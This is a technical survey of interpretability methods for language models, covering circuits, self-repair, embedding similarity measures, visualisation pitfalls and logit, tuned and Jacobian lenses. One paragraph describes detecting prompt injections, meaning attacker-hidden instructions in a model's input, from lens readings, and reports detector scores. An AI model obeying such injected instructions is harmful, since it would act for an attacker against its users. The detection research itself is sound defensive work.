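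### A circuit for finding the right name

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, traced how the smallest GPT-2 completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object. Across 100,000 such sentences, the model gave the right name a higher probability than the repeated one 99.3% of the time, with an average logit difference of 3.56 between the two names. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports an accuracy of 79.7% for the same model and task. That paper probably uses a stricter test than comparing two names, since the right name's probability averaged only 49% in the original study.

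Wang and colleagues found 26 heads, in seven classes, that produce most of the behavior they studied. A set of heads like this, with the connections between them, is called a circuit.

| Class | Where it acts | Where it attends | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous token heads | "went" | First "John" | Record that "John" came just before |
| Duplicate token heads | Second "John" | First "John" | Signal that the name is a repeat |
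| Induction heads | Second "John" | "went" | Send a similar signal |
| S-inhibition heads | Final "to" | Second "John" | Turn the name movers away from "John" |
| Name movers | Final "to" | Mostly "Mary" | Raise the logit of "Mary" |
| Negative name movers | Final "to" | Names | Lower the logit of the name they attend to |
| Backup name movers | Final "to" | Varies | Replace the name movers if these are removed |

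To find the circuit, they worked backwards from the output with path patching. This method replaces a head's output with its output from another text, but only in the input to certain later components. The other text replaced "Mary", "John" and "John" with three unrelated names, which kept the grammar but removed the repetition. Patching the direct path from each head to the logits identified the name movers, which gave 59% of their attention to "Mary" on average.

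Wang and colleagues tested the OV circuit separately because attention alone did not prove that these heads copy names. They passed the vectors of many names through it and checked which tokens it favoured. The original name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

Patching the paths into the name movers' queries identified four S-inhibition heads ("S" stands for subject) that direct the name movers' attention. Without the normal signal from these heads, the name movers gave more attention to the first "John" and less to "Mary". The duplicate token and induction heads, one step further back, pass on mainly where the first "John" is, not which name it is. Altering the position information in their outputs produced at least 88% of the drop that came from altering the S-inhibition heads, while substituting a different name at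 the same position produced less than 8%.

If this account is right, repeating "Mary" too should make the model err more often. Wang and colleagues inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day", and the model rated the wrong name as more likely 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the inserted sentence repeated "John" instead, the figure was 0.4%. They concede that someone could have thought of this trick without knowing the circuit.

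### How good is the account?

When Wang and colleagues mean-ablated every head outside the circuit, the logit difference fell by 0.46, leaving 87% of the original 3.56. They call this closeness to the full model's score faithfulness, a narrower sense of the word than Jacovi and Goldberg's. A simpler circuit, without the backup and negative name movers, came within 0.1 of the full model's logit difference, so matching the score can't show that a circuit contains all the right parts.

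The study proposed a harder test, completeness, which removes the same heads from the circuit and the full model. If the circuit is complete, the two should still behave alike. They did when the removed heads were random or made up one whole class. But a search for the most damaging combinations found sets of heads whose removal left the logit differences of the circuit and the model as much as 3.09 apart, or 87% of the original logit difference. The study also left the MLPs intact, although removing all of them after the first layer leaves the model unable to do the task.

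Wang and colleagues had not worked out how the model represents the position of the first "John". In 2024, researchers examined the attention layers' outputs with sparse autoencoders, which are small networks that rewrite a vector as a sum of a few features. They found three features at the second "John" that indicated whether the repeated name had first occurred before or after the word "and".

The researchers tested this without the autoencoders. They replaced the outputs of the two layers with induction heads with outputs from other sentences. Those sentences had different names and extra filler text, but the repeated name stood on the same side of "and". This preserved about 93% of the logit difference, where 0% is the result of zero-ablating those outputs. Changing only "and" to "alongside" preserved about 43%. The model therefore relies heavily on the word "and", not just on a name's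 place in the text.

This also changes the role of the S-inhibition heads. In "When Mary and John …", they reduce attention to the name after "and", as Wang and colleagues described. In "When John and Mary …", where the answer comes second, they partly do the reverse, increasing attention to the name after "and". Path patching had correctly identified which heads mattered, but the description of their signal was too general. The autoencoders lost important information in the later layers, so they could not be used to trace the whole circuit.

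### When other parts compensate

Wang and colleagues discovered the backup name movers when they removed all the name movers and the logit difference fell by only 5%. Other heads, some of which had behaved differently before, took over the copying. The researchers suspected that this came from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network and so encourages redundancy.

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found compensation in a model with 7 billion parameters trained without dropout. They used factual prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner played, and compared each layer's direct effect on the answer's logit with its total effect, which is how much the logit changes when they replace the layer's output and let everything after it respond. For most layers and prompts, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, although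 one would expect it to be at least as large, since breaking one layer should also disrupt the layers that depend on it.

In McGrath and colleagues' examples, replacing the output of one attention layer made a later attention layer contribute more to the answer. Some late MLPs that had been lowering the answer's logit also lowered it less once the earlier attention layer stopped raising it. McGrath and colleagues call the later attention layer's increased contribution the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads, though they note that the compensation is only partial.

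In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) measured how much the rest of a model compensates when a single head is removed, using ordinary text. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the right token's logit, but removing it lowers that logit by only 0.2, the rest of the model has made up 0.3. They found such repair in several families of models, mostly in later layers. The amount varied greatly from token to token, and sometimes the model did better without the head.

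Even heads in the last layer showed some repair, although only normalisation and the unembedding come after them. Removing a head usually makes the residual stream shorter, so normalisation scales everything else up. Suppose the right token's logit is 10, the head contributes 0.5 of it, and the scale rises by 2%. The logit becomes 9.5 × 1.02 = 9.69, a fall of 0.31 instead of 0.5. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this scaling may account for 30% of the repair of direct effects. How often it happens depends on the type of ablation. On the tokens to which one head in a small Pythia model contributed most, the remaining signal was scaled up in 91% of cases with resample ablation, 99% with mean ablation and 100% with zero ablation.

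Some of what looks like repair may be ordinary processing. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared what successive layers add to the residual stream in unmodified models. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3 and Gemma, a layer often partly reversed what the previous layer had added. The average cosine similarity between neighbouring layers' contributions was about −0.2, where −1 means opposite directions and 0 means perpendicular ones. The reversal also grew stronger or weaker as the earlier layer's contribution did.

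If a researcher removes a layer's output in such a model, the next layer has less to reverse, so the total effect is smaller than the direct effect even though no backup takes over. The late MLPs in McGrath and colleagues' experiment fit this description. The backup name movers don't, because Patrawala and colleagues found no such reversal in GPT-2 and those heads visibly change what they do.

A small ablation effect is therefore ambiguous, because the head may do nothing or may do something that other components can do in its place. Kadem and Zheng point out that if two components perform the same function, removing either one has little effect, while removing both has a large one. The 88 translation heads that Michel and colleagues could remove without a significant change may include many that the model normally uses. Measuring the direct effect alongside the total effect helps distinguish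 the two cases, as does removing a head together with its suspected backups. A head's measured importance depends on what else is allowed to change, so a single number can't fully describe it.

### Heads for long texts and reasoning

Ablation has also helped explain how models use long texts. *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality* (Wu and others, 2024) hid a sentence in a long, unrelated text and asked the model about it. The paper looked for heads whose largest attention weight fell on the hidden token that the model was copying at that moment. Fewer than 5% of heads did this regularly. In Llama 2 7B, 12 of them attended to the needed information regardless of the surrounding text.

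When Wu and others removed these retrieval heads, the models failed to find the sentence and made up answers. Removing randomly chosen other heads did not have this effect. Removing retrieval heads also harmed step-by-step reasoning, in which a model has to refer back to the question and its own earlier steps, more than it harmed answers from memory.

Bogdan and others (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, studied such reasoning one sentence at a time. They found "receiver heads", through which much of the later text attends to the same few earlier sentences. To test whether a sentence matters, they generated 100 continuations from the point where it occurs. They then compared the final answers reached with that sentence to those reached when the model wrote one with a different meaning in its place. In a separate experiment, they blocked attention to one sentence and measured how the model's predictions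 changed in each later sentence. Sentences that set out a plan or backtracked from an earlier step tended to have the most influence.

Blocking every head's attention to a sentence shows that later text depends on that sentence, but not that the receiver heads carry the information. To test that, researchers would need to block attention to the sentence in the receiver heads alone, then compare the effect with that of blocking it in other heads. A small effect could still mean that other heads made up for the loss.

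## What distance and similarity mean in embedding space

A transformer computes with dot products, so looking at which of its vectors are close together is a natural way to try to explain it. Which vectors count as close depends on the measure of closeness and on features of the space unrelated to meaning.

### Three measures that can disagree

Besides the dot product u·v, researchers use Euclidean distance and cosine similarity. The Euclidean distance ‖u − v‖ is the straight-line distance between the end points of two vectors. Cosine similarity divides the dot product by the two lengths:

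cos(u, v) = u·v / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

Cosine similarity depends only on the angle between the vectors and reaches its maximum, 1, when they point the same way. The table compares three vectors with (2, 0), and each is the closest by a different measure.

| Vector | Dot product | Distance | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 10) | 20 | 12.8 | 0.71 |
| (2, 1) | 4 | 1.0 | 0.89 |
| (5, 0) | 10 | 3.0 | 1.00 |

The identity ‖u − v‖² = ‖u‖² + ‖v‖² − 2u·v links distance and the dot product, so the two measures rank vectors in the same order if all the vectors have the same length. Mabrok (2026), in *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models*, uses this identity to show that a model's top prediction is the token whose vector lies nearest to the final hidden vector if all the vocabulary vectors are equally long. Otherwise, the top prediction can be a token whose vector is longer but farther away.

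Two nearby hidden vectors can also produce very different predictions. Mabrok therefore measures a small movement of the final hidden vector by its effect on the output, and defines the movement's squared length as the variance of the resulting logit changes, with each token weighted by its probability. A movement that raises all the logits equally has zero length because it leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged. The formula applies only to the last layer, since an earlier hidden vector still passes through more attention layers and MLPs.

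### Random directions are nearly perpendicular

The cosine similarity between two random directions in *d* dimensions typically has a magnitude of about 1/√d. That is about 0.71 in a plane and 0.016 in the 4,096 dimensions of Llama 3.1 8B.

Patrawala and colleagues derive this by scaling both vectors to length 1, so that the squared coordinates of each vector add up to 1 and each squared coordinate averages 1/*d*. The cosine is then the sum of *d* products of coordinates. Squaring this sum gives cross terms that average zero, because each coordinate is as likely to be negative as positive. The remaining *d* terms average 1/*d* × 1/*d* each, so the squared cosine averages 1/*d*.

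A space of 4,096 dimensions can hold at most 4,096 exactly perpendicular directions, but far more that are nearly perpendicular. The chance that two random directions have a cosine outside ±*c* is at most 2e^(−dc²/2), where *d* is the number of dimensions. At least 25,000 directions can therefore fit with every pair's cosine within ±0.1, and more than 10¹⁷ can fit within ±0.2. This lets a model represent more features than it has coordinates, which is called superposition, as long as the features' directions can overlap slightly.

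A cosine that looks small can therefore be significant. The model's own vectors are a better benchmark for this than the formula for random vectors, because they don't spread evenly over the space. Patrawala and colleagues say that a layer corrects the previous one when the cosine between their contributions is below −0.1, which is more than six standard deviations from zero for random vectors. When they compared the contributions of neighbouring layers on unrelated tokens, the cosines had a standard deviation of 0.033, about what random vectors would have in 940 dimensions. With that standard deviation, −0.1 is only about three standard deviations from zero.

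### Kings and queens

Word2vec, a program that learns a vector for each word from the words that occur near it, popularized the idea that directions in embedding space carry meaning. In 2013, Mikolov and others reported that subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a result whose nearest word is "queen".

The usual test of such analogies excludes the three input words from the possible answers, which makes the results look better than they are. Suppose "king" is at (4, 1), "queen" at (4, 2), "man" at (1, 1) and "woman" at (1, 1.4). Then "king" − "man" + "woman" gives (4, 1.4), which is 0.4 from "king" and 0.6 from "queen". The program answers "queen" only because "king" is excluded. Linzen showed in 2016 that, without the exclusion, the nearest word is often one of the inputs.

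In this example the step from "man" to "woman" points in the same direction as the step from "king" to "queen" but is too short. The test would also give the right answer if the step were almost zero and "queen" were the nearest neighbour of "king". One can distinguish these cases by comparing the two steps, for example their lengths and the cosine of the angle between them.

### A shared offset

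The vectors (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) are perpendicular. If we add (0, 0, 3) to both, they become (1, 0, 3) and (0, 1, 3). Their dot product is 9 and each has length √10, so their cosine is 0.9, although the difference between them has not changed. Even the opposite vectors (1, 0, 0) and (−1, 0, 0) have a cosine of 0.8 after the same addition.

Transformers have offsets of this kind. In *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, Ethayarajh (2019) measured the average cosine between the hidden vectors of randomly chosen words. This average would be 0 if the vectors pointed evenly in all directions, but in GPT-2 it was about 0.6 in layers 2 to 8 and close to 1 in the last layer. This unevenness is called anisotropy, and one can picture the vectors as lying in a narrow cone.

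The size of the effect varies with the model and what researchers compare. *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (2026) used the last hidden vectors of different prompts, and *Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models* (2026) used computer code. *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann, 2026) used text in ten languages. The table gives the average cosine between random pairs.

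| Model | What the vectors represent | Average cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Llama and Mistral | Ends of prompts | About 0.2 |
| Pythia | Ends of prompts | About 0.8 |
| CodeLlama | Code | At least 0.74 in every layer |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | Code | At least 0.84 in every layer |
| BLOOM-560M | Text in ten languages | 0.86 in one middle layer |
| Qwen3-8B | Text in ten languages | 0.99 in one middle layer |

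A cosine of 0.85 would therefore indicate a close relationship between two prompts in Llama but would be below average for Qwen3-8B. CodeLlama is a version of Llama, so the gap between 0.2 and 0.74 probably reflects the choice of vectors as well as the model. Comparing tokens within a prompt also gives different results from comparing separate prompts, because those tokens share much of their context.

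Ethayarajh subtracts the average cosine of random pairs, separately for each layer. Unrelated words then score zero on average, but the scale remains compressed. In the example above, the opposite vectors would score 0.8 − 0.9 = −0.1. *Code-Switching Reveals Language Anchoring in Multilingual LLMs* (2026), which found averages above 0.90 in several Qwen models, also describes a version that divides the result by 1 minus the average. That gives −0.1/0.1 = −1, which is correct here. Centring instead removes the offset itself, by subtracting the average vector from every vector before computing any cosines.

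Some comparisons are still valid when an offset is left uncorrected. In the example, identical vectors still have the highest cosine and opposite ones the lowest, so each vector keeps the same nearest neighbours. Holmström and colleagues tested four measures of how much a model shares its representations between languages. One counts how often each token's five nearest neighbours come from another language. Centring changed this measure by only 0.003 on average.

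Across 21 models, the measure had a rank correlation of 0.90 with how well a model trained on English tasks performed them in other languages. A standard measure that compares the overall arrangement of sentences had a correlation of 0.14. The 21 models come from only five families, so they are not 21 independent tests.

### A few dominant coordinates

An offset can be concentrated in a few coordinates. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, split the cosine between two token vectors u and v into one term per coordinate, uᵢvᵢ/(‖u‖ ‖v‖), and averaged each term over 500,000 random pairs of tokens. In layers 10 and 11 of XLNet, an early transformer whose token vectors have 768 coordinates, a single coordinate accounted for more than 99% of the average cosine. One coordinate in the last layer averaged 180, while the others averaged about −0.08 with a standard deviation of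 0.77.

If such a coordinate were constant, it would raise every cosine, but the other coordinates would still determine which pairs are most similar. If it varies, it can determine that itself. Suppose the third coordinate is 10 in half of the vectors and −10 in the rest. Then (1, 0, 10) has a cosine of 0.98 with (−1, 0, 10), although their other coordinates are opposite, and a cosine of −0.98 with (1, 0, −10), which differs from it only in the third coordinate. Centring doesn't help, because the third coordinate already averages zero.

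To test whether a few coordinates dominate cosine similarity, Timkey and van Schijndel deleted the coordinates that contributed most and recomputed the cosines. In BERT's layer 11, the cosines recomputed without the top coordinate explained less than 5% of the variation in the original ones. In GPT-2's last layer, the cosines recomputed without the top three explained 23%. A researcher who ranked pairs of words by cosine in these layers would mostly be ranking them by one to three coordinates.

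The dominant coordinates matter much less to the models' predictions. When Timkey and van Schijndel set them to zero in the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, the predicted probabilities hardly changed. These coordinates respond mainly to periods and to the first position in the text, where massive activations also occur. In layers 2 to 11 of GPT-2, pairs of first tokens had an average cosine similarity above 0.99, compared with 0.62 for pairs of tokens elsewhere.

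The simplest remedy is to standardise, which means subtracting each coordinate's average and dividing by its standard deviation. In the example, this reduces the third coordinate to 1 or −1, so that it counts no more than the others. Timkey and van Schijndel compared standardising with three alternatives, using 4,577 pairs of words that people had rated for similarity:

- subtracting only the average vector, which failed in the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where the dominant coordinates vary most;
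- also removing the seven directions with the most variance, which generally helped but not in the last layers of GPT-2 and RoBERTa (a variant of BERT);
- replacing each coordinate's value with its rank within the vector, which helped in every layer but often less than standardising.

Standardising improved agreement with the ratings in every layer except BERT's early ones. The last layers then did about as well as the middle ones, although earlier studies had concluded that the last layers lose information about word meaning. Timkey and van Schijndel also repeated Ethayarajh's analyses without the dominant coordinates and found that his results depended heavily on those coordinates.

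Agreement with human ratings shows that the vectors contain information about word meaning, but not that the model uses it in the way a cosine suggests. Standardising also enlarges coordinates that barely vary, which may be mostly noise, and it does not correct every bias. Zhou, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2022), in *Problems with Cosine as a Measure of Embedding Similarity*, found that cosines between BERT's vectors understate how similar people judge frequent words to be, even after accounting for words with several meanings.

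Splitting a cosine similarity into one term per axis can be useful if the axes have meanings. Yamagiwa, Oyama and Shimodaira (2024), in *Revisiting Cosine Similarity via Normalized ICA-transformed Embeddings*, first apply independent component analysis, which looks for axes whose values are statistically independent. Each term then measures how much two embeddings have in common along one interpretable axis. The separate terms are more informative than a single number because two texts may be similar in topic, style or language.

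### Is anisotropy inherent to transformers?

Gao and others (2019) and Biś and others (2021) traced anisotropy to rare tokens. During training, each prediction pushes the vectors of the wrong tokens away from the current hidden vector. Rare tokens are almost always among the wrong ones, so their vectors drift in much the same direction. Biś and others found that subtracting the average vector removed nearly all the anisotropy.

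Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024) argue in *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers* that rare tokens can't be the whole cause of anisotropy. They found strong anisotropy in models that read and predict single characters or bytes, which don't have many rare tokens. They also found it in speech transformers and most image transformers, but not in most convolutional image networks. Even an untrained transformer layer produced vectors slightly more similar to each other than its inputs were.

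Godey and colleagues compared saved versions of a BERT model from different stages of training. As training progressed, the average query and the average key in a head drifted in similar or opposite directions, their dot products grew larger, and the head's attention became concentrated on fewer tokens. The researchers suggest that training favours concentrated attention and that the drift is a way to achieve it.

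This is good evidence against rare tokens as the only cause, but calling anisotropy "inherent" is too strong. Two of the image transformers showed little or none, and the language models Llama and Mistral showed much less than GPT-2. Anisotropy distorts measurements that don't account for it, but it doesn't seem to harm the model itself. In Holmström and colleagues' study, the two families that did best across languages, Qwen3 and SmolLM3, were also the most anisotropic.

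### Arbitrary scaling

Rescaling embeddings can make two unrelated-looking items look similar without changing the model's predictions at all. Suppose the items have vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1), which are perpendicular, and the model uses them only by taking dot products with other vectors, such as (3, 1). Those dot products are 4 and 2. If we double the first coordinate of each item's vector and halve the first coordinate of the other vector, giving (1.5, 1), the dot products are still 4 and 2. But the items' vectors are now (2, 1) and (2, −1), and their cosine has risen from 0 to 0.6.

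Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024), in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, studied a common type of recommender system that predicts which items a user will like from dot products between user vectors and item vectors. They proved that if training penalises only the size of the predictions, rescaling the vectors' dimensions can change the cosines while leaving the solution equally good. In the extreme case, rescaling makes every item perpendicular to every other, so the cosine similarity between any two different items is zero. If training penalises the user and item vectors separately, rescaling changes the penalty and the cosines are unique, but that doesn't guarantee that they measure similarity of meaning.

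The proof covers only linear models. Steck and colleagues expect similar or worse problems in deep networks but don't demonstrate them. In transformers, whether cosine similarity is arbitrary depends on which vectors one compares. Within an attention head, one can double a coordinate of every key and halve the same coordinate of every query without changing any attention score. In models that rotate queries and keys by position, one has to rescale coordinates in pairs. One can rescale values and the output matrix in the same way. The cosine between two keys or two values is therefore partly arbitrary, although penalties on large weights during training may limit which scalings the model learns.

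The residual stream has less freedom, because stretching one coordinate changes the result of normalisation and so what every later layer receives.

Steck and colleagues suggest training a model on cosine similarity, and developers of text-embedding models for search often do this. The cosine then reflects whatever counted as similar in the training data, such as a question and a passage that answers it. Another suggestion is to compare the model's predictions instead of its vectors. Two items then count as similar if the model recommends them to the same users, and no rescaling can change that.

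### Two-dimensional pictures

Papers often show hidden vectors as a scatter plot with a colour for each category. In 4,096 dimensions, 4,097 points can all be the same distance from each other, but in a plane only three can. Every such plot must therefore distort some distances.

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction in which the vectors vary most, then the perpendicular direction with the most remaining variation, and plots the vectors along these two axes. This projection can shrink the distance between two points but never increase it, so points that are far apart in the plot are also far apart in the original space, while neighbouring points may be far apart in a direction that the plot leaves out. If one coordinate varies much more than the others, an entire axis can reflect little besides that coordinate.

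A PCA plot can hide information even when its two axes account for most of the variance. In the middle layers of Qwen3, SmolLM3 and the larger BLOOM models, two components contained 98% of the variance, out of 1,024 to 5,120 dimensions. Holmström and colleagues trained simple classifiers to identify which of ten languages a hidden vector came from. The classifiers did no better than chance when they used the two main components, so a PCA plot would have suggested that these layers don't distinguish languages. With only the remaining components, they were right 96–99% of the time.

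The other two common methods, t-SNE and UMAP, focus on neighbours. t-SNE converts the distances from each point into probabilities that other points are its neighbours, then arranges the points in the plane to match those probabilities as closely as it can. It scales distances according to the density around each point, so tight and loose clusters may look equally large. UMAP links each point to its nearest neighbours, then pulls linked points together in the plane and pushes others apart. Both methods usually preserve close neighbours fairly well, but neither reliably preserves cluster sizes or the distances between clusters. With some settings, t-SNE can show clusters in random data.

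Researchers also use these methods to group data automatically. In *Manifold Bandits*, McKenzie, Hansen and Wang (2026) sort training problems by a language model's hidden vectors. They reduce the vectors with PCA, keeping 95% of the variance, then apply UMAP and a clustering program. They test the pre-UMAP vectors to decide whether to divide a group further, so UMAP's distortions don't affect that decision. The clusters still depend on UMAP, but that matters less for choosing a varied set of problems than it would for a claim about how the model organises mathematics.

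A visible cluster may also reflect a property other than the one used to label it. *Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models* found that, in Qwen2.5-Coder, a programming language's similarity to English depended heavily on the average length of the code samples, with a rank correlation of up to 0.96 in absolute value. Clusters in a plot coloured by programming language could therefore reflect differences in sample length.

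Before drawing a conclusion from a cluster plot, a reader should check the following:

- which layer the vectors come from, whether each point is a token or an average over a text, and whether first tokens are included;
- whether the researchers centred or standardised the vectors;
- how much variance the axes contain, if the plot uses PCA, and whether the categories also differ in the directions left out;
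- whether the clusters persist with other settings and random seeds, if the plot uses t-SNE or UMAP;
- whether points in the same cluster are also close neighbours in the full space;
- whether the categories differ in length, punctuation, word frequency or position in the text;
- whether changing the vectors along the apparent difference changes the model's output.

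## Reading hidden vectors as words

The distance between two hidden vectors can show that they are similar, but not what either one stands for. To find that out, researchers try to translate individual vectors into words. The unembedding does this for the final hidden vector, and researchers can also apply it, sometimes with modifications, to vectors from earlier layers.

### The logit lens

The simplest method is the logit lens, which the pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist introduced in *interpreting GPT* (2020). It takes the hidden vector h after some layer, skips all the later layers, and applies the final normalisation and the unembedding matrix:

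softmax(norm(h) W_U)

The tokens with the highest probabilities are the model's provisional guesses about the next token.

nostalgebraist ran the largest GPT-2, which has 48 layers, on part of the abstract of the GPT-3 paper. At "aut", the start of "autoregressive", an early guess was "oreceptor", and later layers replaced it with the correct "oregressive". After "model with 175", an early guess was "million". Later layers settled on a comma, although the next word was "billion". Very early layers sometimes gave nonsense such as "Garland", the next ones gave words of the right part of speech, and the guesses then improved gradually.

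In another text, the phrase "when people say plasma" appeared once and then began again. GPT-2 correctly predicted "plasma" the second time, but the word ranked first only in the last few layers. The earlier layers may still have held information about the repetition in a form that the unembedding can't read, and nostalgebraist warned that the lens shows only part of what is in a vector.

### Why it works, and where it fails

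Each layer adds to the residual stream instead of replacing it, so using the lens after layer 10 is the same as running the model with every later addition set to zero. The results could still be unreadable, because each layer could rotate the whole vector and the last one could undo the rotations. The model's predictions would be identical, but the lens would show nonsense in between. nostalgebraist suggested two reasons why GPT-2 doesn't work like this. A layer that adds to its input can easily leave most of it unchanged, and training penalises large weights, which favours many small changes over a few big ones.

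The lens works less well on some other models. In *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) found no interpretable predictions before layer 21 in an example from the open model GPT-Neo-2.7B, even with a version of the lens that keeps the last layer. In two other open models, BLOOM and OPT 125M, the top guess in more than half the layers was often the current token rather than a plausible next token.

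They also found that the lens is systematically biased towards some words. They averaged its probability for each word over a dataset, did the same for the final layer, and measured the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two averages, which is zero when they are identical. The divergence was 4 to 5 bits in most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B. The same measure was 0.0068 bits between the final predictions of a Pythia model with 160 million parameters and one with 12 billion. A word's probability may therefore rise through the layers of GPT-Neo only because the lens underestimates it in early layers.

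Belrose and colleagues give two explanations. First, the vectors that later layers add may have an average far from zero, so setting them to zero would give the unembedding a kind of vector it never normally receives. Second, the directions in which hidden vectors vary most drift from layer to layer, and a few dominant coordinates appear in some layers but not others.

### The tuned lens

The tuned lens corrects for both problems by training a matrix A and a vector b for each layer. It computes Ah + b, then applies the final normalisation and the unembedding as before. Training leaves the model fixed and adjusts A and b to minimise the KL divergence between the model's final prediction and the lens's, averaged over many texts. A starts as the identity matrix, so the tuned lens starts as the logit lens. Belrose and colleagues trained on about 66 million tokens per model, which took less than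 an hour on a machine with eight graphics processors.

The tuned lens had much lower perplexity than the logit lens in all the models tested, and much less bias towards particular words. A lens trained on the base model LLaMA 13B also worked well on Vicuna, a chat model that other developers made from it.

In one application, the researchers tried to detect prompt injections, which are instructions that an attacker hides in a model's input. They recorded the lens's predictions at every layer of Pythia 12B and looked for unusual sequences. On a set of yes/no questions, two standard outlier detectors scored 0.99 and 1.00 with the tuned lens, and 0.89 and 0.61 with the logit lens (1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance). But another method also scored 1.00 by measuring only how unusual the hidden vectors were in one middle layer, so the detection didn't require translating vectors into words.

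### When the lens supplies the answer

A trained lens might output the answer before the model has computed it. Suppose the hidden vector so far contains only the information that the question is about a planet's colour. If "red" is the usual answer to such questions in the training texts, the lens can learn to output "red" from that vector, although the model hasn't yet identified the planet.

Belrose and colleagues reduced this risk by training the lens to match the model's predictions rather than the correct next tokens. In the first of two causal checks, they searched for the directions whose mean ablation most affected the lens's output, then ablated the same directions in the model. At layer 18 of a 24-layer Pythia model, the effects on the lens and the model had a rank correlation of 0.89, and no direction had a large effect on the lens but a small effect on the model.

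In the second check, they replaced the ten most important directions with values from another text and tested whether the lens's prediction and the model's final prediction changed in similar ways. The changes were more similar in later layers, and somewhat more similar for the tuned lens than for the logit lens.

These checks show that the lens reads information the model goes on to use. They can't show that the model has already drawn the conclusion the lens displays, because the information "a planet's colour" would pass both checks. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026), an Anthropic study mainly of the company's model Claude Sonnet 4.5, reports that the lens can display a conclusion before the model has drawn it. On a prompt that required the model to identify Mars before answering "red", the tuned lens showed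 "red" from 38% of the model's depth onwards and never had "Mars" as its top guess. In roughly the first third of the layers, almost all of the tuned lens's advantage over the logit lens came from b, which is the same for every input.

### Splitting a logit among heads and layers

The logit lens decodes the combined output of the embedding and all the layers so far. Direct logit attribution splits a logit into the direct contributions of the embedding, the heads and the MLPs. If the normalisation is held fixed, the contributions of the embedding and the first ten layers add up to the logit-lens score after layer 10. To explain why a model gave one word a higher logit than another, researchers split the difference between the two logits in the same way.

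A small example shows what this method misses. Suppose the residual stream has three coordinates. The unembedding uses the first as the logit of "red" and the second as the logit of "Mars", and ignores the third. Layer 1 identifies the planet, and layer 2 adds twice the third coordinate to the first.

| Stage | Hidden vector | "red" | "Mars" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | (0.5, 0, 0) | 0.5 | 0 |
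| After layer 1, which adds (0, 1, 1) | (0.5, 1, 1) | 0.5 | 1 |
| After layer 2, which adds (2, 0, 0) | (2.5, 1, 1) | 2.5 | 1 |

Direct logit attribution credits layer 2 with all of the 2-point increase for "red" and layer 1 with none. But without layer 1 the third coordinate would be 0, layer 2 would add nothing, and the logit of "red" would fall by 2. The S-inhibition heads in Wang and colleagues' circuit are a real example, because they influence the answer mainly by changing where the name movers attend.

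### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee and colleagues built a lens that includes these indirect effects. A Jacobian is a matrix of rates of change. Here it gives how much each coordinate of the final vector changes when a coordinate of a hidden vector changes slightly. They computed the Jacobian for the current and all later positions, then averaged over positions and 1,000 prompts to get a matrix J for each layer. The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, multiplies a hidden vector by J before applying the final normalisation and unembedding. Setting J to the identity matrix gives the logit lens.

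The averaging is meant to separate a vector's usual effect on the model's output from its effect in one particular text. In the example above, the Jacobian after layer 1 has an entry of 2 linking the third coordinate to "red". On that prompt alone, the lens would score "red" at 2.5 and "Mars" at 1. If layer 2 makes this link in only one prompt in ten, the average entry is 0.2, and "red" scores 0.7. The lens then displays the intermediate step, "Mars", rather than the final answer, "red".

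The table shows the top readings on the Mars prompt, with layers given as a share of the model's depth.

| Lens | About 38% to 58% | Later layers |
|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | Fragments such as "vah" and "valea" | "Mars", then "red" |
| Tuned lens | "red" | "red" |
| J-lens | "color" | "Mars", then "red" |

Claude Opus 4.5 correctly answered "( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =". The J-lens ranked 21 highest at about 71% of the model's depth, 42 at about 79%, and 49 only in the final layers. Across six sets of prompts with known intermediate steps, the J-lens recovered more of these steps than either of the other two lenses, though its lead over the logit lens was modest on two of the sets. It was the worst of the three at predicting the model's next token. Gurnee and colleagues consider this an advantage, and it probably is for finding intermediate steps.

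### The J-space and the evidence for it

The J-lens assigns one direction to each token in the vocabulary. There are more tokens than dimensions, so some combination of these directions can reproduce almost any hidden vector. Gurnee and colleagues therefore define the J-space more narrowly, as the set of vectors that are sums of positive multiples of a few token directions, usually no more than 25. The J-space part of a hidden vector never accounts for more than 10% of the variance.

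To test whether the model uses this small part, they swapped one concept for another. To swap "spider" for "ant", they measured how much of each token's direction a hidden vector contained, exchanged the two amounts, and left everything perpendicular to both directions unchanged. For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the swap changed the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 such two-step questions, swapping put the expected new answer first in 54% of trials with Claude Haiku 4.5 and in 70% with Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

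The "spider" direction might contain some of "8", in which case the swap would replace the answer directly. Gurnee and colleagues compared swaps of the intermediate concept with swaps of the answer, starting at different depths. Swaps of the intermediate concept took effect earlier, by about 17% of the model's depth, which suggests that the model used the concept before it had computed the answer.

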